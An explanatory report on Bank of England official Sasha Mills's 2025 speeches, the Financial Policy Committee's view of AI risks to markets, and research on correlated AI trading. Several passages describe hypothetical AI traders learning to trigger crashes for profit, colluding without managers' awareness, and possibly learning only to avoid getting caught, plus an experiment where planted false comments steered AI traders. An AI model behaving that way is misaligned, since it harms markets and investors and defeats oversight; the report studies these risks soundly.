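# Sasha Mills, the Bank of England and the market-wide risks of AI in finance

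## Who is Sasha Mills, and what did she say about AI in 2025?

Sasha Mills is Executive Director for Financial Market Infrastructure at the Bank of England, the UK's central bank. Her part of the Bank supervises the clearing houses, securities depositories and payment systems that British markets use to complete their trades. Most share purchases and salary payments pass through at least one of these firms.

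In April 2025 a Bank of England committee warned in a report on AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, that AI-based trading strategies could lead firms to act alike in a crisis and so amplify it. Mills gave at least four speeches that year and mentioned AI briefly in two of them, mostly as a useful tool.

Mills has worked in and around financial markets for more than thirty years. From 2018 she led the directorate that plans how to deal with failing banks, building societies, investment firms and clearing houses, according to her official Bank of England biography, *Sasha Mills*. Before that she made policy for banks and insurers. She now also represents the Bank on the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, an international standard-setting body, and helps develop international policy on margin, the security traders post against their losses. She still held the post when she spoke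 on digital assets on 1 October 2026, according to Proof of Talk's conference profile, *Sasha Mills*.

### What the infrastructure does

A financial market infrastructure, or FMI, is a system that clears, settles or records payments and trades for many firms at once. The Bank of England supervises three types, listed in its *Financial market infrastructure supervision*. Payment systems move money between accounts. Central securities depositories record who owns which shares and bonds, and make sure securities change hands when a trade settles. The third type is the central counterparty, or CCP.

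A CCP is a clearing house that stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if one of them defaults, up to the resources it holds. Suppose a bank agrees to sell bonds to a pension fund for £100 million in three months' time. Once a CCP clears the deal, the bank owes the bonds to the CCP and the CCP owes them to the fund. If the bank fails while the bonds are trading at £103 million, the fund still gets them at the agreed price, and the CCP has to cover the £3 million difference. It first uses the bank's margin, the cash or securities that a trader must post to cover possible losses on a position. It uses its other resources only if the margin falls short.

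A CCP tends to ask for more margin when prices swing widely, which is when traders can least spare the cash. Regulators call this procyclicality, the tendency of a rule or behaviour to strengthen a market movement already under way.

The case for CCPs rests partly on the failure of the US investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Mills (2025), in *Financial Market Infrastructure (FMI) regulation in a changing world*, recalled that Lehman's creditors dealt fairly easily with losses on its cleared derivatives, because the bank had already deposited collateral at its CCPs. They needed years to deal with the positions that no CCP had cleared. But she also told the firms in her audience that "in managing risk, FMIs centralise it". An outage at a CCP or a payment system simultaneously affects the large banks that depend on it.

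Mills said that CCPs clear trillions of pounds' worth of contracts "day in, day out" and that the UK's securities depository, Euroclear UK & International, settles nearly a trillion pounds of transactions. HM Treasury's *Letter from Chancellor of the Exchequer to Governor*, sent in July 2025, puts the depository's figure at around £400 billion a day. The two figures may measure different things, but a day's stoppage would be serious on either.

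### How her job differs from the Financial Policy Committee's

The April 2025 report, *Financial Stability in Focus*, came from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. The report opens with the FPC's main concern, which is the risk that problems spread until the financial system cannot provide services the economy needs (systemic risk). The FPC can therefore take an interest in anyone whose behaviour might spread problems, including hedge funds and banks' trading desks.

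As Executive Director for financial market infrastructure (FMI), Mills sits on the Bank of England's Financial Market Infrastructure Committee. The Bank's *Financial Market Infrastructure Committee* also lists as members the Governor, the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, three Bank members appointed by the Bank's governing board, and at least three independent members. The committee took on its current legal role in January 2024. The Bank's *Terms of reference for the Financial Market Infrastructure Committee* gives it the task of carrying out the Bank's functions towards FMIs, including supervision.

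In *Balancing the productivity opportunities of financial technology and AI* (2024), Randall Kroszner, an economist who served on both committees, described the FPC as the body that identifies, monitors and mitigates systemic risks, and the FMI committee as the one that supervises the infrastructures. The Bank executive director with a seat on the FPC is Nathanaël Benjamin, who leads the financial stability directorate. The Governor and the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability belong to both bodies, which makes it easy to attribute a warning from one part of the Bank to an official in another.

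Financial stability is the main legal duty of Mills's side of the Bank, but since 2024 the Bank of England has also had to act, so far as reasonably possible, in a way that facilitates innovation in clearing and settlement. Her speeches often encourage trying new technology, which may partly reflect personal conviction but is also in line with the duty Parliament set.

Correlated behaviour means firms buying or selling the same things at the same time, for whatever reason. Herding strictly means traders ignoring their own information to follow others, but officials often use the word for any correlated behaviour. Sarah Breeden, the Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, told a parliamentary committee in an April 2026 letter that the Bank's tests would focus on "herding" that could amplify selloffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial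 System* (2026). The letter also covered AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. Liquidity provision means standing ready to buy and sell, so that others can trade quickly without moving the price much. If all the providers stop at once, even modest selling can push prices down a long way.

### The speeches, in order

On 10 February 2025 Mills addressed the chairs, chief executives and independent directors of the UK's FMIs. Her three priorities for the year were keeping services running through disruption, safe innovation, and the financial strength of CCPs. She mentioned AI in the part on innovation, where she said that new technologies, "when safely implemented", could help to keep FMIs resilient. Her example was the "huge potential" of AI as a tool to help monitor market activity and risk. Finadium's trade-press report, *BoE's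 Mills outlines regulation priorities for FMIs*, led with that remark, which gives it more prominence than it had in the speech.

Her other remark that day was about the Bank's own work. She suggested that more computing power and techniques such as machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, might help supervisors assess firms' resilience, for example by letting them run stress tests more often and against a wider range of scenarios. In a stress test of a CCP, the supervisor imagines a severe market fall and the default of some of the CCP's members, then works out whether margin and other resources would cover the losses. Each scenario takes effort to build and run, so supervisors can examine only a limited number. Mills described the wider testing as a possibility ("may also allow us") and announced no project.

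Ten days later, on 20 February, she spoke at an event on faster settlement hosted by the accounting firm KPMG. Her speech, *Innovation in UK Financial Markets* (Mills, 2025), does not mention AI. It is about "T+1", the plan for UK share and bond trades to settle one business day after the trade instead of two, from 11 October 2027. A CCP that carries a trade for one day instead of two runs less risk, so it needs less margin. Mills estimated that the change might release about £1 billion, counting only the margin behind UK share trades. The Bank calculated this figure by applying the reduction seen in another country that had already made the switch.

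Mills talked a good deal about automation in her T+1 speech, but she was referring to the handling of settlement instructions, not AI. Many firms still handled these instructions, which tell a depository what to settle, by hand and in differing formats. She urged them to adopt a common template and automate the process.

On 2 July Mills gave a keynote at City Week, a London finance conference. The Bank had billed it as *The Bank of England's approach to innovation in digital assets and payments* but published it as *Building tomorrow's markets: the digitalisation of finance* (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE speech building tomorrow's markets the digitalisation of finance*, 2025). A full transcript could not be found, so the evidence is second-hand. The longest quotations are in Lambert's *Time for a "New Generation" Financial System that's Fit for London* (2025), and the fullest summary is the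 law firm Hogan Lovells' *Bank of England* (2025). Neither mentions AI. Both may have left out a passing remark, but a financial journalist and a team of lawyers would have been unlikely to miss a substantial passage on AI and markets.

They report that Mills made a case for rebuilding old systems. She cited a Bank survey in which 75% of spending on post-trade infrastructure went on "keeping the lights on". She wanted the industry to move beyond one-off demonstrations of two linked technologies, distributed ledger technology (DLT) and tokenisation. DLT is a shared record of transactions that several parties hold and update together. Tokenisation means representing an asset, such as a bond, as a digital token on such a ledger. Mills also discussed stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against an ordinary currency. Lambert quotes her warning of "cascading failures", which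 she said could follow if market participants were not certain that they owned what they had bought, or that a payment had gone through. The phrase sounds like the language of the AI debate, but she was not talking about AI.

Mills (2025) mentioned AI again on 8 October, at an industry conference in Amsterdam. In *From new ideas to new market structures*, she followed a long passage on distributed ledgers with a single sentence saying that AI, machine learning and "data-driven innovations" could improve how FMIs run their operations and build resilience. She named no particular use.

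The other AI passage in that speech, the most concrete in any of the four, is about the Digital Securities Sandbox. In this scheme, firms can issue, trade and settle securities on new technology under real regulation, but within set limits. Mills said the Bank asks applicants and participants to send all their regulatory material in machine-readable form, so that it can "leverage the efficiencies from AI in our reviews". Software can then extract and compare the contents of an application without someone first retyping or reformatting it. She did not say how much of a review AI performs, or whether it plays any part in the decision.

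She returned to such uses in an interview of 15 January 2026 with the European clearing houses' association, which appears in Mondo Visione's *EACH's Women In Clearing Series* (2026). Looking ten years ahead, she expected AI to improve clearing houses' risk models and to drive tests of firms' operational resilience. She also gave a general caution that regulators would have to be sure they fully understood the new technologies in the market.

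### The risks she did stress

Mills did talk at length about risk in 2025. Some of the same risks come up in discussions of AI, so it matters what each of her warnings was about.

| Risk | Speech | What she tied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 10 February | Attackers' growing sophistication, for FMIs' systems in general |
| Failure of outside suppliers | 10 February | Outsourcing and third-party technology |
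| Procyclical margin calls | 10 February | Volatile markets, with geopolitics as one cause; no technology |
| Sudden outflows of bank deposits | 2 July | Stablecoins |
| New cyber weaknesses | 8 October | Connections between distributed ledgers |
| Concentration on shared platforms | 8 October | Programmable ledgers |

As an example of supplier risk, Mills cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. She noted that it had not severely affected the firms in the room, but used it to press them on their own suppliers. She also pointed to the new regime for critical third parties, under which the UK Treasury can designate suppliers to financial firms for direct oversight if their failure could threaten financial stability. A company that provides AI models to many banks might one day fall under that regime,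 though Mills did not raise the possibility.

On margin, she told CCPs to be aware of the risks they can create while managing their own, and described transparency as the remedy. New international standards aim to help the firms that post margin understand how much a CCP might require in future, and how quickly its requirements respond to the market, so that they can prepare. Her remarks on margin apply whether people or AI systems are trading.

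In October, Mills warned of "concentration risk" and dependence on "specific technologies or platforms" in "programmable ecosystems", where code on a shared ledger moves money or assets automatically once certain conditions hold. Such a platform becomes more useful as more firms join, so one or two may end up with most of the market, and everyone then depends on them. This warning is the easiest to misread because the FPC has a similar worry about many firms relying on the same few AI models. Mills proposed interoperability, meaning that platforms should be able to work with one another from the start. That would do little about traders whose models reach the same conclusions.

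The February and October texts do not mention herding, AI trading or firms relying on similar models. Mills did ask for care with new technology of every kind, which would include AI. In October she said she might ask an established firm introducing something new whether it creates new risks or dependencies, how the firm will govern them, and how it will manage the changeover. A clearing house that wanted to set margin with an AI model should expect these questions. But they cover one firm's controls, and a supervisor could get good answers from every firm it oversees while the traders who use those firms were all selling the same bonds.

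Mills did not discuss AI trading in these speeches, but that is weak evidence of what she thinks about it. She was speaking about market infrastructure to the people who run and use it, and clearing houses do not bet on prices the way hedge funds do. The Bank of England's warnings about AI-driven selloffs came from the FPC and Breeden, not from these speeches.

Two sources are easily mistaken for Sasha Mills's 2025 views on AI. The first is her speech to the Tokenisation Summit, which covers stablecoins, tokenised collateral and the sandbox but not AI. Its Bank of England web address contains "2025", but Mills refers to that year as already over and sets priorities for 2026, and Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech on the UK's digital finance future* (2026) dates the speech to 29 January 2026. The second is the "Mills Review", which covers AI in retail financial services but is by Sheldon Mills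 of the Financial Conduct Authority, a separate regulator.

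## How does the Financial Policy Committee think AI could destabilise markets?

The Financial Policy Committee worries most that AI could lead many firms to hold similar positions and then sell them together when prices fall. It also thinks that AI trading models might learn to profit from turmoil and so help to cause it. In a report the Bank of England published on 9 April 2025, the committee presented both as things that could happen as firms adopt more advanced AI, not as things it had already seen.

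The FPC considers a financial system stable if it absorbs shocks rather than amplifying them. Most of its argument about markets follows from the idea that a firm can manage its own risks well and still add to instability, because it has little reason to consider how its selling affects everyone else.

### The four areas

The FPC identified four areas of concern, including financial markets and the core decisions of banks and insurers, such as whom to lend to and what to charge for cover. If many banks built their lending models on the same flawed open-source component, they would all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply to the same kinds of borrower. When the losses came, they might all cut back their lending. The FPC compared this to the 2008 crisis, when much of the industry mispriced the same debt. It described banks' use of AI in managing credit risk as "still in its infancy",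 though insurers already used AI widely in pricing.

The FPC was also concerned about reliance on AI suppliers. Financial firms generally buy their most powerful models from outside, and even those that build their own may rent the computing power. If many banks ran their customer services on the same model, an outage could stop all of them from making urgent payments. The damage would depend largely on how quickly they could switch to another supplier.

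The remaining area is cyber attacks. Criminals could use AI to impersonate a customer or colleague convincingly, or to corrupt the data a bank uses to train its own model. But banks can also use AI to spot attacks, and the FPC called the overall effect on financial stability uncertain.

### How similar models could lead to simultaneous selling

Firms might end up with similar trading models by buying them from the same few vendors, training different models on the same data, or separately settling on the same design because it works best. Suppose two funds' models have both learned from past prices that a certain pattern tends to come before a rise in government bond prices. Both funds will buy bonds when the pattern appears. Neither has copied the other, so this is correlated behaviour and not herding in the strict sense.

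In calm markets this may do no harm, and prices may even reflect news sooner. It causes problems when prices fall and the holders have borrowed to buy. A fund that has borrowed £9 for every £1 of its own loses a fifth of its own money when its holdings fall by 2%. It may then have to sell some of them to reduce its debt, which pushes the price down further. Other funds with the same holdings then lose money and have to sell too. The FPC calls this a fire sale. It noted that fire sales in core bond markets matter to the rest of the economy, which those markets help to fund.

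The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the FPC. Suppose that N firms each place a net order to buy or sell every day. The orders average zero, each has a standard deviation of s, and any two firms' orders have a correlation of r. The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances, s² each, plus a covariance of r s² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of firms:

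Variance of total order flow = N s² [1 + (N − 1) r]

With 100 firms and s of £10 million, the standard deviation of the total is £100 million if r is zero, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. It is about £554 million if r is 0.3. Even an r of 0.05 raises it to about £244 million, because the variance of the total is the sum of 100 individual variances and 9,900 covariances.

Suppose that dealers can absorb £200 million of net selling in a day before prices drop sharply, and that the daily totals follow a bell curve. Net selling exceeds that amount on about one day in 44 with no correlation, and on more than one day in three with a correlation of 0.3.

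Each firm's own orders are no more variable than before, so a supervisor who inspected the 100 firms one at a time would see no change. The calculation may understate the problem because it leaves out the further selling that falling prices can force, but it also leaves out buyers drawn in by lower prices, who would soften the fall.

In its April 2025 report, the FPC focuses on firms' positions and forced selling. It does not warn that automated firms might stop providing liquidity in a crisis, though that is a reasonable worry because it would make the fall even worse.

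### Models that learn to profit from a crisis

The FPC's other market scenario involves trading models that act with little human direction. Developers can train such a model by trial and error, rewarding it for making money. It might learn that it earns most on days when prices swing violently, perhaps because other firms' models sell at predictable points. It could then learn to trigger those swings by selling just before those points are reached, even though nobody had instructed it to cause a crash.

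Models might also learn to collude. If two of them trade against each other for long enough, both may learn to compete less hard because they make more money that way. The FPC thought that this could happen without the human manager's "intention or awareness", partly because people often cannot tell why a complex model acts as it does. UK rules forbid market manipulation and make senior managers accountable for what happens in their areas. Those rules still apply when a model does the trading, but they are less likely to deter manipulation if the manager doesn't know that anything is wrong.

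A fire sale requires many firms to hold the same assets, but a single model with enough money behind it could in principle exploit everyone else's weaknesses. More variety among models would therefore help with fire sales, the FPC's main worry, but might do little to stop such a model.

### How sure was the FPC?

The FPC gave no probabilities for these risks. It called the practical effects of AI-driven trading on markets "uncertain" and mostly described what "could" happen. On the risk of correlated positions, it cited an International Monetary Fund exercise in which people in the industry named herding and market concentration as the top risk from generative AI in capital markets. This is evidence of their concerns, but the exercise did not measure how similar their trades are.

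The FPC was more tentative about models that exploit a crisis. This would require autonomous trading models, which the FPC wrote "do not yet appear to be in widespread production". Fourteen months later, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, still said trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

The FPC's own report contains some of the best evidence against its main worry. The Bank talked to hedge funds that trade by systematic rules and to principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. These firms tended to build their models in-house, so they were less likely to end up with similar models by buying from the same vendor. They also found that no single technique generally beat the others, which gave them little reason to converge on one. Shared data could still make their models similar, and the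 FPC thought that more of these firms might adopt neural networks over time.

A lack of data also limits what such firms can do with AI. A model that only predicts a price has a clear task and, in markets such as shares and foreign exchange, plenty of historical data to learn from. A model that also decides when and how much to trade needs far more data, which many markets do not have. The shortage slows adoption, but it also makes any model they deploy more likely to behave oddly in conditions it was not trained on, which a crisis is likely to bring.

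The FPC accepted that AI could also make markets safer. Better use of data might help heavily indebted firms avoid being caught out by price moves, so fewer would have to sell. It also cited the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, for the idea that investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, which might make holdings less alike. On the FPC's account, AI could therefore increase or reduce correlation.

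The FPC planned to monitor developments through a regular survey of firms, a forum with industry and supervisors' conversations with the firms they oversee, but proposed no new rules for AI trading. It said that if AI significantly increased correlations, it might have to adjust its existing work on borrowing by funds and other non-banks. It acknowledged that such an increase could be hard to detect, because firms use AI inside their own processes and the effects may not show up straight away in market data.

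### Where the argument came from

The FPC's market scenarios closely follow a speech that Jonathan Hall, one of its external members and a former trader, gave at the University of Exeter in May 2024. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) described two imaginary trading systems built on neural networks, Val and Flo. He stressed that the views were his own and that the systems were possible future ones, not anything he could see in the market.

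Val looks for assets whose price differs from their fair value. It outperforms human traders because it can process more information, so it attracts their investors' money and eventually drives them out. Hall had seen this happen on a small scale. Early in his career, traders raced to react to US employment figures, but computers now react so fast that it makes no sense for a person to try.

Val makes prices more accurate in good times. But as more money pursues the same opportunities, each one becomes less profitable, and firms have to borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that almost collapsed in 1998 without using neural networks. The FPC later conceded that herding risks "are not new", but AI could make them worse.

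Hall called his belief that AI would increase correlation an "intuition". He reasoned that human traders each understand only part of the picture, and their different blind spots stop them all doing the same thing. Models that can read everything would lose that variety once the industry had agreed on the best design. He accepted that models with different data or time horizons might stay diverse, and that AI could make markets more varied at first and less so later.

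Flo studies other traders instead of fair value. The idea that a model might learn to amplify a shock because instability is profitable comes from this example. Hall suggested training such systems on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they had learned to value compliance or only to avoid getting caught. He also wanted stress tests for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks, since these might not show in ordinary conditions.

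He came closer to warning about liquidity than the FPC later did. He cited a simulation in which AI traders that had learned to collude made the market less liquid, and he worried that the self-reinforcing selling seen in past "flash crashes" might spread from high-frequency traders to algorithms with much larger positions. Neither point appears in the April 2025 report.

In Hong Kong on 31 October 2024, Sarah Breeden repeated Hall's concern about models "learning the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Breeden 2024, *Engaging with the machine*). Hall had expected competition among traders to make firms alike, but Breeden pointed to a lack of competition among AI suppliers. The largest models cost so much to build that only a few companies can build them, so users may end up relying on the same few.

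Breeden did not think AI yet called for new measures to protect the system as a whole. She announced that the FPC would publish its own assessment early the next year. In that assessment, the FPC included both her explanation and Hall's, and credited Hall, one of its members, with the point that a market full of autonomous AI traders might be more efficient but less resilient.

### How Mills's speeches compare

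Mills and the FPC agreed that AI could help people monitor risk. They also shared several concerns, but only the FPC linked these to AI. The table compares the FPC's April 2025 report with Mills's speeches from February and October that year.

| Subject | FPC | Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risk | AI could help firms avoid forced sales | AI could help monitor markets and risk |
| Regulators' own use of AI | Searching large volumes of text | Reviewing sandbox documents |
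| Cyber attack | AI could help attackers and defenders | A threat to FMIs; no link to AI |
| Supplier failure | An AI model used by many firms could fail | A risk to FMIs; no link to AI |
| Dependence on a few systems | Common AI models and suppliers | Shared ledger platforms |
| Unclear responsibility | Who is liable for an AI model's decision | Who is accountable on a decentralised ledger |
| Procyclicality | AI could increase it in trading | Margin calls; no link to AI |
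| Correlated trading | Central market concern | Not mentioned |
| Models that exploit stress or collude | Possible with autonomous models | Not mentioned |
| Mispriced lending | Possible if banks share a flawed model | Not mentioned |

The FPC and Mills overlap most on suppliers. Both used the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as their example, but the FPC also imagined a similar outage at an AI company, while Mills discussed only outsourcing in general.

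In October she also warned of a liquidity risk unrelated to AI. New trading and settlement platforms could split the market into separate pools if they did not share common standards, and buyers and sellers on different platforms might then struggle to find each other. This is a separate problem from correlated selling because it could happen even if every trader thought differently.

### Why the trading risks may be missing from her speeches

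Mills did not explain in these speeches why she left out AI trading, so her reasons can only be inferred. One plausible reason is that her job does not include supervising the funds that trade. But Kroszner, who sat on both the FPC and the committee that supervises infrastructure, said in May 2024 that both were alert to the risks of AI. Her job also cannot explain why she did not connect AI to cyber attacks or supplier failure, since she is responsible for both.

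Her audience of FMI leaders may also have mattered in February, but that explanation fits October less well, because she was then addressing a conference of the wider securities industry.

The February speech also came two months before the FPC's report, so Mills could not have cited it. But she could have cited the speeches by Hall and Breeden, which were already public, and she thanked Breeden among the colleagues who contributed to her remarks. She still left out the trading risks in October, six months after the report was published.

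A better explanation is probably that the October speech was mainly about other technology. The FPC's members also did not regard AI trading as an emergency. A week later Hall told a parliamentary committee that AI in finance did not yet pose a systemic risk but needed constant vigilance, according to Gerace (2025), in *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring*. If Hall, who had done more than any other member to develop the argument, thought the danger still lay ahead, a colleague speaking mainly about other subjects could reasonably have left it out.

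## Is there evidence that AI makes traders act alike?

AI models tend to make similar trades when researchers give them the same information, and one experiment suggests that more capable models behave more alike. But this evidence comes from laboratories and simulated markets. Few UK firms let AI trade on its own, so there is little real-world behaviour to measure yet.

### How much trading does AI do?

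The best source on AI use by UK financial firms is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. The figure was 75% in the previous survey, the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but the regulators warned that the two surveys differed in scope and covered different firms.

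Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about AI agents. Most used agents to help people make decisions, and many used agents in more than one kind of role.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, but seek human approval for some steps | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

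The 2% amounts to about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Each firm counts equally in these percentages, whatever its size, but two large trading firms could matter more than dozens of small insurers. The percentages may also understate AI's influence on trading. If ten fund managers ask similar models for advice and usually take it, their trades could become more alike even though a person approves every one.

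The 2024 survey found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same.

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms considered most important to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. 凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

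The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such companies. This concentration matters more for outages than for trading, because two banks can rent servers from the same company and run different models on them.

Respondents to the UK survey named the amplification of cyber risk as the most significant systemic concern. Herding and market concentration ranked highest in the International Monetary Fund exercise that the FPC cited. However, that exercise was about capital markets, while the UK survey included many firms that trade little.

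### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd in the strict sense, by ignoring their own information to follow others. The two economists, from the US Federal Reserve system, repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, using AI models instead of people.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act in turn, and each may buy, sell or do nothing. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. A market maker adjusts the price after every trade. The traders state in advance what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so the researchers can tell when someone would make the same trade with either.

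Hansen and Lee used four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the simpler version, everyone knows that all the traders have signals, and the price fully reflects past trades, so a trader should always follow their own signal. The models did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

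In one such case the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales. Two agents chose to buy even on a bad signal. One reasoned that a bad signal still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so the asset's expected value was 30. Its reasoning overlooked what the sales implied about other traders' signals. In a real crash, buyers like these might slow the fall but would probably lose money.

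The second version makes herding profitable. The market maker believes there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value, so the price moves slowly. Traders who receive a signal know that something has happened. If the first two traders buy, the price rises from 50 to only about 58 under Hansen and Lee's formulas. But a third trader with a bad signal should value the asset at about 69, because the two purchases probably reflect good signals. That trader should ignore the bad signal and buy.

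The models never herded, although herding would have been the better choice in just over a third of their decisions. They followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. This may be because the models often ignored the earlier trades. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was the best choice. The models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Simply describing a model as a professional trader who maximises profit made little difference. Asking for profit would therefore not be enough to produce herding, but a firm might produce it by training a model on which trades make money.

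The comparison with people is imperfect because the professionals played for real money and the models' training data may have included accounts of the original experiment. But if the models were only repeating the theory, they should have herded when it predicts herding.

### How traders can act alike without copying

The traders in Hansen and Lee's study received separate private signals, so following their own signals tended to keep their trades varied. Real firms often read the same news and use the same data, so the results do not show that AI makes traders less alike.

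The effect can be large, even without herding. Suppose eight traders always follow their own signals, and each signal is right 70% of the time. If the signals' errors are independent, all eight trade the same way only about 6% of the time. If all eight receive the same signal, they always trade the same way, and 30% of the time they are all wrong.

In another test, Hansen and Lee changed the signals' colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. If many firms had used that model, its bias would have led them all to make the same mistake, even if they weren't watching each other. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the change, so better models may remove some shared errors.

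Hansen and Lee did not test for collusion, which the FPC also worried about.

### Are more capable models more alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested directly for correlated behaviour. They gave seven language models 64 invented trading situations that differed in the gap between price and true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They asked each model about each situation five times and averaged its answers.

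If a share worth $120 sells for $100, most sensible traders will buy it, so their agreement proves little. Ross and colleagues therefore used a regression to remove the part of each model's trades that was explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the rest matched between every pair of models.

Pairs of more capable models were more alike. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained about 48% of the variation in similarity between pairs when capability was measured by a public ranking of chatbots, and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability was statistically significant with both measures.

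Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This result fits Hall's argument, that good models will converge, better than it fits Breeden's concern about a few suppliers. But it is weak evidence against Breeden's concern, because the test could easily have missed a real effect. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-company pairs.

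Ross and colleagues also calculated how much of the models' shared behaviour would remain in a large group. If each model's remaining trades have variance s² and the average correlation between them is r, the variance of the average across N models is:

Variance of the average = (1 − r) s²/N + r s²

This is the order-flow formula from the FPC discussion above, divided by N². Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. The researchers put the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.3 was enough to make heavy net selling frequent.

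Real trading firms would not necessarily have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five answers removes some of each model's randomness, so single decisions would probably match less closely. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, which makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are. Some of the agreement may be sensible, since every model saw the same price movements and analysts' views.

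### When acting alike helps and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues next put three models into a simulated market for one asset. In each run, copies of a single model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the researchers measured how closely the price followed.

The price followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced the random ones. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between price and value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The AI traders had a roughly accurate estimate of the value and mostly traded towards it, so acting alike pushed the price closer to it.

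The researchers then had every agent read eight false comments in each round, claiming that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. When the comments were ordinary and mixed, every AI trade moved the price towards true value. With the false comments, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

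Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst on this measure, but a sample of three is too small to establish a pattern. There is stronger evidence that the same agents could steady the market or distort it, depending on what they read.

The test was also harsh, because all eight comments agreed in every round and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The test therefore partly measured whether the models would obey planted text. Ross and colleagues did not run the test on people, who might have been misled too.

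### Could models disagree in calm markets and agree in a crisis?

Traders' past trades may not show how alike their models are. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) distinguish a model's forecast from its representation, the features it picks out of the market data before forecasting.

Suppose two funds' models both forecast the market using only recent price trends and trading volume. One gives more weight to trends and the other to volume, so their forecasts often differ. But neither uses data on how much other funds have borrowed, so neither will predict a wave of forced selling caused by heavy borrowing.

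In Qiu and Han's mathematical model, each agent's forecast is a weighted sum of features. They show that the difference between two agents' forecasts has an upper limit, which depends on how much the agents' weights and features differ. The limit falls as the features become more alike, but agents with the same features can still make different forecasts if their weights differ.

The agents also take larger positions when markets have been calm. Without trading costs, each agent's position is proportional to its forecast divided by the variance of recent returns. Halving volatility therefore quadruples the position for a given forecast. If volatility then doubles back to its old level, the agent's target position falls by three quarters. If most agents own the asset, they all sell at the same time. Trading costs slow this adjustment.

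Qiu and Han call the link from shared features to instability a hypothesis. Their model explains how this could happen, but it is not evidence that trading firms' systems share features in this way. If they do, a regulator who compared firms' trades in calm markets could conclude that the systems were more varied than they are.

### What is the Bank simulating?

The Bank of England is running an experiment with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. The BIS launched the project in June 2026 and describes it in *Project Logos* (2026).

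The partners are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare how these managers and others that follow fixed rules interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints. They also want to find out what makes the managers' decisions more or less correlated, especially under stress. Breeden said the work would help show which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding, Computer Weekly reported.

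Fixed-rule managers are a more useful comparison than the random traders in Ross and colleagues' market, because simple rules can also make everyone sell at once, for example if they all require a sale after a 10% loss. If the AI managers and the fixed-rule managers all sell at once in the simulation, the cause may be the constraints they share rather than AI.

In the April 2026 letter, Breeden used "herding" broadly to mean correlated behaviour, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Hansen and Lee's finding that models rarely copy others therefore does not settle the Bank's question.

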